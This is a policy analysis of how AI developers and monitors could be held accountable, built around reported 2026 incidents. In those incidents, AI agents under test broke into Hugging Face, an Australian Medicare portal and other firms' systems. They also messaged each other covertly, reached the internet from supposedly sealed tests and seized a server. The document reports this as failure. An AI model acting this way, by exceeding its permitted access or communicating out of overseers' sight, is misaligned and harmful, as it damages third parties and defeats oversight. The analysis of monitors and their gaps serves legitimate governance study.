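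These deadlines would be unworkable if they applied to every kind of alert. The one-hour rule should cover only a few grave events, such as unauthorized access to someone else's computers. Staffing even one duty desk around the clock takes at least five people, because a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40 of them.

Now suppose the monitor says nothing. Its program has already sent the supervisor the time, type and reference number of the alert, but none of the conversation. When no report arrives by 3 p.m., the supervisor's system marks the alert as overdue and the duty officer calls Rowan, so the monitor's silence has caused an hour's delay. Rowan has a separate duty to report, so it cannot excuse itself by claiming it thought the monitor had reported.

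The monitor then has a week to explain. If it missed a deadline, the law could presume that it broke its duty unless it showed a good reason, such as a communications failure. This is stricter than section 19(g), under which the SEC has to show that FINRA neglected to enforce the rules. A monitor could accept this standard more easily for failing to pass on an alert than for failing to detect misuse. The supervisor could fine the monitor or remove the manager responsible, and after repeated failures the supervisor could take over the work on Rowan.

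The supervisor might do nothing either. If so, it should have to record its reasons within the week and send them to its inspector general. The payroll company, which received its own warning or heard from Rowan, would also have good reason to complain.

The case is hardest when the program raises no alert. The payroll company might discover the break-in weeks later, and deadlines would then run from its complaint. The monitor would first have to find out why the program missed the break-in, and the supervisor should not let the monitor investigate its own mistakes alone.

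### Antitrust law and lawsuits for damages

Securities law shows how public supervision can protect competitors from antitrust claims when they make rules together. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange could be liable under antitrust law for making its members cut their telephone wires to a Texas broker without telling him why. No public agency had the power to review that decision. Twelve years later, the Court let the exchange fix its members' commission rates, because the SEC had power over the rates and was actively using it.

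Thomas wants Congress to write an antitrust exception for coordination on safety. The exception should cover sharing alerts, agreeing on test methods and following rules the supervisor has approved, but not prices, hiring or private deals about when to release a model. If an industry-wide slowdown became necessary, the supervisor should order it in public so that a smaller developer could challenge the decision. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning has no supervisor, so it would have a harder time claiming such protection without a new law.

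Federal courts of appeals have held that SROs are immune from private claims for damages over their regulatory work, much as judges and prosecutors are. For instance, an investor generally cannot sue FINRA for failing to catch a fraud. The immunity does not cover an SRO's commercial activities. In 2007 a court allowed a suit over Nasdaq advertisements that had promoted the shares of a company that turned out to be fraudulent.

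Suing the public supervisor would not help much either. Madoff's victims tried to recover their losses from the SEC and failed, because federal law bars most claims over officials' discretionary decisions. If courts treated an AI monitor like FINRA, the payroll company could sue Rowan, but probably not the monitor that ignored the alert or the agency that supervised it.

There are good reasons to give monitors some immunity. A monitor that feared a ruinous lawsuit after every mistake might decline the work, or report everything and overwhelm the supervisor with false alarms. Without immunity, developers could also sue over every unfavourable finding. But these reasons don't justify protecting a monitor that knowingly hides an alert, so Congress could keep the immunity for honest mistakes and allow claims for deliberate concealment, perhaps with a limit on damages.

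Congress would also have to decide which monitors to protect. The courts gave SROs immunity because SROs do governmental work under public supervision, so a licensed monitor hired under contract by a developer might not qualify. A rich developer could then respond to a damaging report with a lawsuit the monitor could not afford to fight.

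## Finding the accountability gaps in the incidents of 2026

The payroll company in the Rowan example would learn within an hour that an AI agent had entered its servers. In 2026, real organizations took far longer to learn of such intrusions, and several did not detect them on their own.

A dated timeline of an incident can help explain its accountability gaps. For each date, the timeline lists who knew, whom they told, who could have acted, and who was later accountable in Bovens's sense, meaning they had to explain their conduct to someone who could judge it. Problems often show up where the names don't match, such as when one organization knew and another had the power to act.

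The timeline also distinguishes mistakes from accountability gaps. A mistake is a bad decision by someone who had the facts and the power to act, and better training or a second opinion might prevent the next one. An accountability gap is a harm or failure for which nobody had to act, explain themselves or face consequences. It can remain even when everyone does their assigned job well.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

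In July OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of two models, one of which it used only for internal research. Agents running on them broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that staff had several earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have.
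- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary.
- On 5 July, after a server failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it, and they shut it down.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests.

The people leading incident response did not know at the time how much the agents' messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

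Hugging Face contained the attack, disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After new alerts on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials that its agents had taken, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI learned that its agents were behind the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

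In the 14 days between the June alert and the break-in, people at OpenAI could have stopped the tests and had good reason to consider it. Letting the tests continue was a mistake. The accountability gap was outside the company, where nobody received the alert or could ask why the tests went on.

Within OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees safety decisions and can halt a model's release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reported in September that the public did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. It also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to this oversight, and the committee's members work part-time. OpenAI (2026) had said in July that the committee would oversee the company's review of the incident, which meant reviewing its own inaction if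 it had known of the warnings.

Outside reviewers could not settle this either. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the decisions of late May and 27 June. Their 91-page analysis covers the agents' behaviour during the attack in detail, but it is not a full inquiry into the company. Officials with legal powers may find out more. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent a subpoena by late August, and that 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents.

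Staff may have had another warning. In September, Fortune (2026) described research by Nightingale into OpenAI agents that had been exchanging messages on a German wiki. Their activity stopped abruptly after people or entities with links to OpenAI visited the site, and the researchers infer that employees found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI apparently did not disclose the episode. The inference is plausible, but the visits cannot show who at OpenAI understood what was happening.

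### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an internal OpenAI agent, which staff had asked to research medical spending, gained unauthorized access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister as calling the impact "relatively minor".

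The delays are more worrying than the damage. Many of the dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes these messages.

| Date | What happened | Days since the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 55 |
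| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and tell the national cyber security centre | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have heard | 93 |
| 24 September | Australia announces the breach | 98 |

Apparently nobody knew about the Services Australia breach for up to 55 days. The agency's systems had not detected the agent, and OpenAI found it only by reviewing records of past agent runs after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it told Australia, and the news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office.

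A requirement to report within 72 hours of discovery, like the one New York will impose for critical incidents, would have cut OpenAI's 29-day reporting delay to three days and the total from 93 days to 67. It would not have shortened the 55 days before discovery.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is sensible, but a developer can state in its first notice that the facts are unconfirmed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI's own reporting framework puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Security is a good reason to delay publication, since the victim may need time to fix the fault, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim.

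OpenAI sent its notice to a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day and that also received hoaxes. The prime minister said Sam Altman had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch". Australia's government also had questions to answer, and accountability partly worked in its case. A senator asked for the correspondence, so parliament can now compare the government's account with its emails. Parliament would find it much harder to get OpenAI's internal records.

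### The tests run by Irregular

Irregular, a cybersecurity firm that tests models for several frontier developers, was the outside evaluator in this case and was part of the failure. Models that treated their environment as a sealed simulation had internet access and broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection at the time.

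The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates to April. The company began looking for incidents on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and had found all three by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three victims. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. Irregular contacted other developers in late July.

| Developer | When it learned | When the public learned |
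|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23–24 July, from its own review | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September |

Meta's statement omitted the test date and the victim's name, according to ARY News' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's model entered three companies' systems in May. Google confirmed this 50 days after Anthropic's disclosure.

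Irregular has since confirmed that all four companies' announcements concerned the same issue. Before that, the public could easily have read them as separate failures. If four developers had lost control of their models, each company would need better models or containment, whereas one badly prepared test calls for better supervision of a supplier.

Irregular could see the kind of pattern across rival developers that an industry-wide monitor would want to know about, but those developers were its customers. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explains that it timed its report to follow the developers' public statements "out of respect for their respective processes". According to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026), the firm had earlier refused to say whether other clients were affected. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism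 over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts criticized the firm's report for leaving out the total number of incidents.

In Irregular's defence, the problem was hard to spot. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and the records of a hacking test contain a lot of suspicious activity even when the test goes to plan. Checking the internet connection beforehand would have been much easier than finding the problem afterwards, and either company could have done it. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is the right approach, but nothing obliges other developers to take it.

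Government evaluators can fail in a similar way. On 25 July, Britain's AI Security Institute began a test in which models from OpenAI and another developer acted outside the intended limits. According to OpenAI (2026), the Institute noticed this on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until six days later, on 3 August. The Institute detected the problem far sooner than Irregular or Anthropic had.

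### Five kinds of gap

A *remit gap* exists when nobody is responsible for watching or acting on a particular kind of conduct. Madoff's fraud does not qualify, because the SEC was responsible for his advisory business even though FINRA was not. The Hugging Face case comes closer, because OpenAI says an internal research model did most of the work, and as The Next Web points out, the EU's reporting duty may not cover that model. The AI Office would have a stronger argument that the duty covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, because OpenAI sells it. Not For Private Gain found a similar gap in the framework OpenAI published to comply with California's law and the EU's code, since it largely covers models the company deploys externally.

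In an *information gap*, the watcher knows about a problem and the regulator does not. Irregular knew for weeks that its tests had affected several developers, and apparently had no duty to tell a regulator. The reported terms for the evaluators invited by Anthropic and OpenAI could leave the same gap. OpenAI's 29-day delay over the Medicare portal had a similar effect, because the agency that could fix the portal did not know about the problem.

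A *reliance gap* opens when each party assumes that another is checking. Peregrine's auditors relied on a bank confirmation that came from the firm's founder, not the bank. Anthropic and Irregular each seem to have relied on the other to make sure the tests were sealed. A simple test for this gap is to ask each organization who checked a particular safeguard, then ask that person for the record. If two organizations name each other, neither has checked it.

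An *authority gap* exists when a monitor knows about a problem but cannot stop it. The 2026 cases provide little evidence of one, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular could all stop their own tests once they understood the problem. Hugging Face could defend its servers but could not switch off the agents, though it also did not know whose they were. The gap would have mattered much more if an outside monitor had seen the alert of 27 June, disagreed with OpenAI's staff and been unable to overrule them.

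A *redress gap* leaves victims with no one they can realistically hold liable. The law is too unsettled to say whether the 2026 victims face one. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) that a mainstream security company could face lawsuits and possibly regulatory action over similar mistakes. But models from several developers attacked the same website during Irregular's tests. The site's owner would have to work out which model did what, and how much of the blame belonged to Irregular. If courts gave monitors the immunity that self-regulatory organizations enjoy, the owner might have one fewer company to sue.

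Criminal law may not help much because it often depends on what a person knew or intended, and Hugging Face's chief executive has said he believes no one at OpenAI had malicious intent. Australia's government has asked a taskforce whether anyone broke the law over the Medicare portal and whether the law is suited to AI.

### Four harder settings

Each gap varies with the kind of developer and how people use its models. The table below is an analysis of where the gaps would probably appear, not a record of what has happened.

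| | Internal use | Downloadable models | Foreign developers | Businesses that build on a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Some duties begin only at release | Nobody may have the job of watching a private copy | The law may cover only models sold in the country | AI and industry regulators may each leave the product to the other |
| Information | Only the developer has the records | The developer may receive no records | The victim's government may depend on a foreign company's notice | The business and the developer each hold part of the record |
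| Reliance | Outsiders assume the developer's monitoring covers internal tests | Users assume the original safety tests still apply after changes | Each country assumes the developer's home regulator is checking | The business relies on the developer's filters, and the developer on the business's supervision |
| Authority | An invited evaluator can only ask the company to stop | Nobody can recall every copy | A government can restrict local sales but not work done abroad | A monitor of the developer may have no power over the business |
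| Redress | The victim may not know whose agent it was | The user may be anonymous or unable to pay | The victim may have to sue abroad | Each company may blame the other |

Downloadable models are the hardest of the four, because giving a monitor more power over the developer does not help if the developer no longer controls the model. ComplexDiscovery mentions an incident during a test of Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, using software from Britain's AI Security Institute. A firm called Frontier Security ran the test, so it is the natural party to answer for the incident, but if an unknown person had been running Kimi at home, there might have been nobody to question.

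Every American oversight design has a weakness when the developer and the victim are in different countries, as OpenAI and Australia are. If an American monitor had found the Medicare incident in July and reported it only to the US Commerce Department, Australia would still have been waiting for a warning, from the department rather than from OpenAI. The law would need to require that the victim be warned directly, wherever it is.

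These incidents may not predict how agents that businesses build on a model will behave, because the tests used models without their usual safeguards. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI found its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the ordinary ChatGPT setup. Still, a business that adds its own tools and permissions changes that setup. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but says the risk is "no longer hypothetical". Before deployment, the business and the developer should agree in writing who reads the agent's alerts and who notifies any victims.

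### Would another arrangement have changed the outcome?

These answers are inferences, because none of the arrangements existed. Hindsight also makes the important alerts look more obvious than they were to the people on call.

Suppose each arrangement had been running since January 2026 and covered internal use. The supervised industry body requires incident reports within 72 hours and audits developers' monitoring, but does not see their daily alerts. The licensed monitor has full access and reports to a public agency every six months, as under the FRONTIER Act. Resident inspectors work on site, read a sample of serious alerts, and belong to an agency that can stop a test.

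| | Supervised industry body | Licensed monitor | Resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably no change | Possibly prevented, if it followed internal tests daily | The best chance of prevention |
| Medicare portal | Entry not prevented, but notice perhaps 26 days sooner | Little change without a duty to warn victims | Entry probably not prevented, and notice sooner only if their agency warned Australia |
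| Irregular's tests | The best chance of one prompt warning to all developers | More control over Irregular, but perhaps more misplaced trust | A fair chance of catching the unchecked connection |

An industry body would probably not have heard about the early signs at OpenAI, because the staff who saw them did not think the signs justified stopping the tests. A monitor that reported twice a year would also have been too slow unless it read alerts between reports. Inspectors could have asked on 28 June why the evaluation was still running, and would have had about two weeks to get an answer and a decision.

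Inspectors might still have failed to get the tests stopped. Suppose they had a 50 percent chance of noticing any one warning, a 50 percent chance of judging it serious, and a 50 percent chance of persuading their agency to stop the tests in time. They would succeed with a single warning 12.5 percent of the time. With three independent warnings, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, they would have about a 33 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If each 50 percent figure were 80 percent instead, that chance would be about 88 percent. An agency that hesitated, as the nuclear regulator did over Davis-Besse, would lose much of the benefit of having inspectors on site.

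None of the three would likely have prevented the Medicare entry, because OpenAI itself did not notice it until August. The industry body has an advantage after an incident, because it could require members to telephone victims directly and could keep a list of emergency contacts at government agencies. A telephone call still would not have guaranteed quick action in Canberra.

The industry body would have been most useful in the Irregular case. Once Anthropic had reported its incidents, the body could have told every member to check its tests with Irregular and published a single account of all the incidents. Google's customers and rivals would not have had to wait until September for the information. The body would need a duty to publish, because members embarrassed by an incident might prefer to keep it confidential.

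A licensing agency could have demanded a full count from Irregular and suspended its licence if it refused. But Irregular might well have qualified for a licence, and developers might then have checked its work less carefully. Inspectors at Anthropic could have asked who had confirmed that the test was offline, but they might have missed the problem if they had no access to the contractor. Any right of access should therefore include contractors that run a developer's tests.

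These comparisons include only incidents that came to light. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official whom Gallagher and colleagues interviewed, said that Anthropic found its cases "because they started looking for them". Nobody knows what the hidden cases have in common, and including them might make a different oversight arrangement look better.

### The cost of overlap

No arrangement does best in all three cases, which is a reason to combine them. The direct cost might be affordable. The earlier estimate for inspectors at six companies was $66 million a year, and a second group of monitors of the same size would double it. The supply of experts is a bigger constraint than money, because the same few people are in demand everywhere. Each additional monitor would also have questions for the developer's staff to answer, and would give hackers another target, as the attacks that METR (2026)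 disclosed in August show.

Overlap can also make each watcher less careful. In the earlier example, two watchers that each caught 70 percent of serious frauds, with unrelated errors, would together catch 91 percent. If each caught only 45 percent because it relied on the other, they would together catch just under 70 percent, about the same as one careful watcher at twice the cost.

Responsibility also becomes less clear. Australia's taskforce includes the prime minister's department, the national cyber security coordinator, the signals intelligence agency, the AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI and Services Australia. All have a legitimate interest in an AI agent that enters a government website. But if OpenAI had emailed all six in September, each might have assumed another was handling the incident. One of them should be responsible for each incident from the first notice until it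 closes the case or another body accepts it in writing, much as one self-regulatory organization takes over another's duties under a Rule 17d-2 plan. The others can receive copies.

A second watcher is most useful against mistakes. Another reader of the 27 June alert might have disagreed with the staff on call, especially if that reader had evidence the staff lacked. Most accountability gaps need a different remedy. Legislators can close a remit gap by giving an existing body the job, and an authority gap by giving it the power to act. Information gaps call for a duty to tell the victim and the regulator, and redress gaps call for a rule on who pays. Adding a watcher may even make a reliance gap worse, unless one person has to sign for each check.
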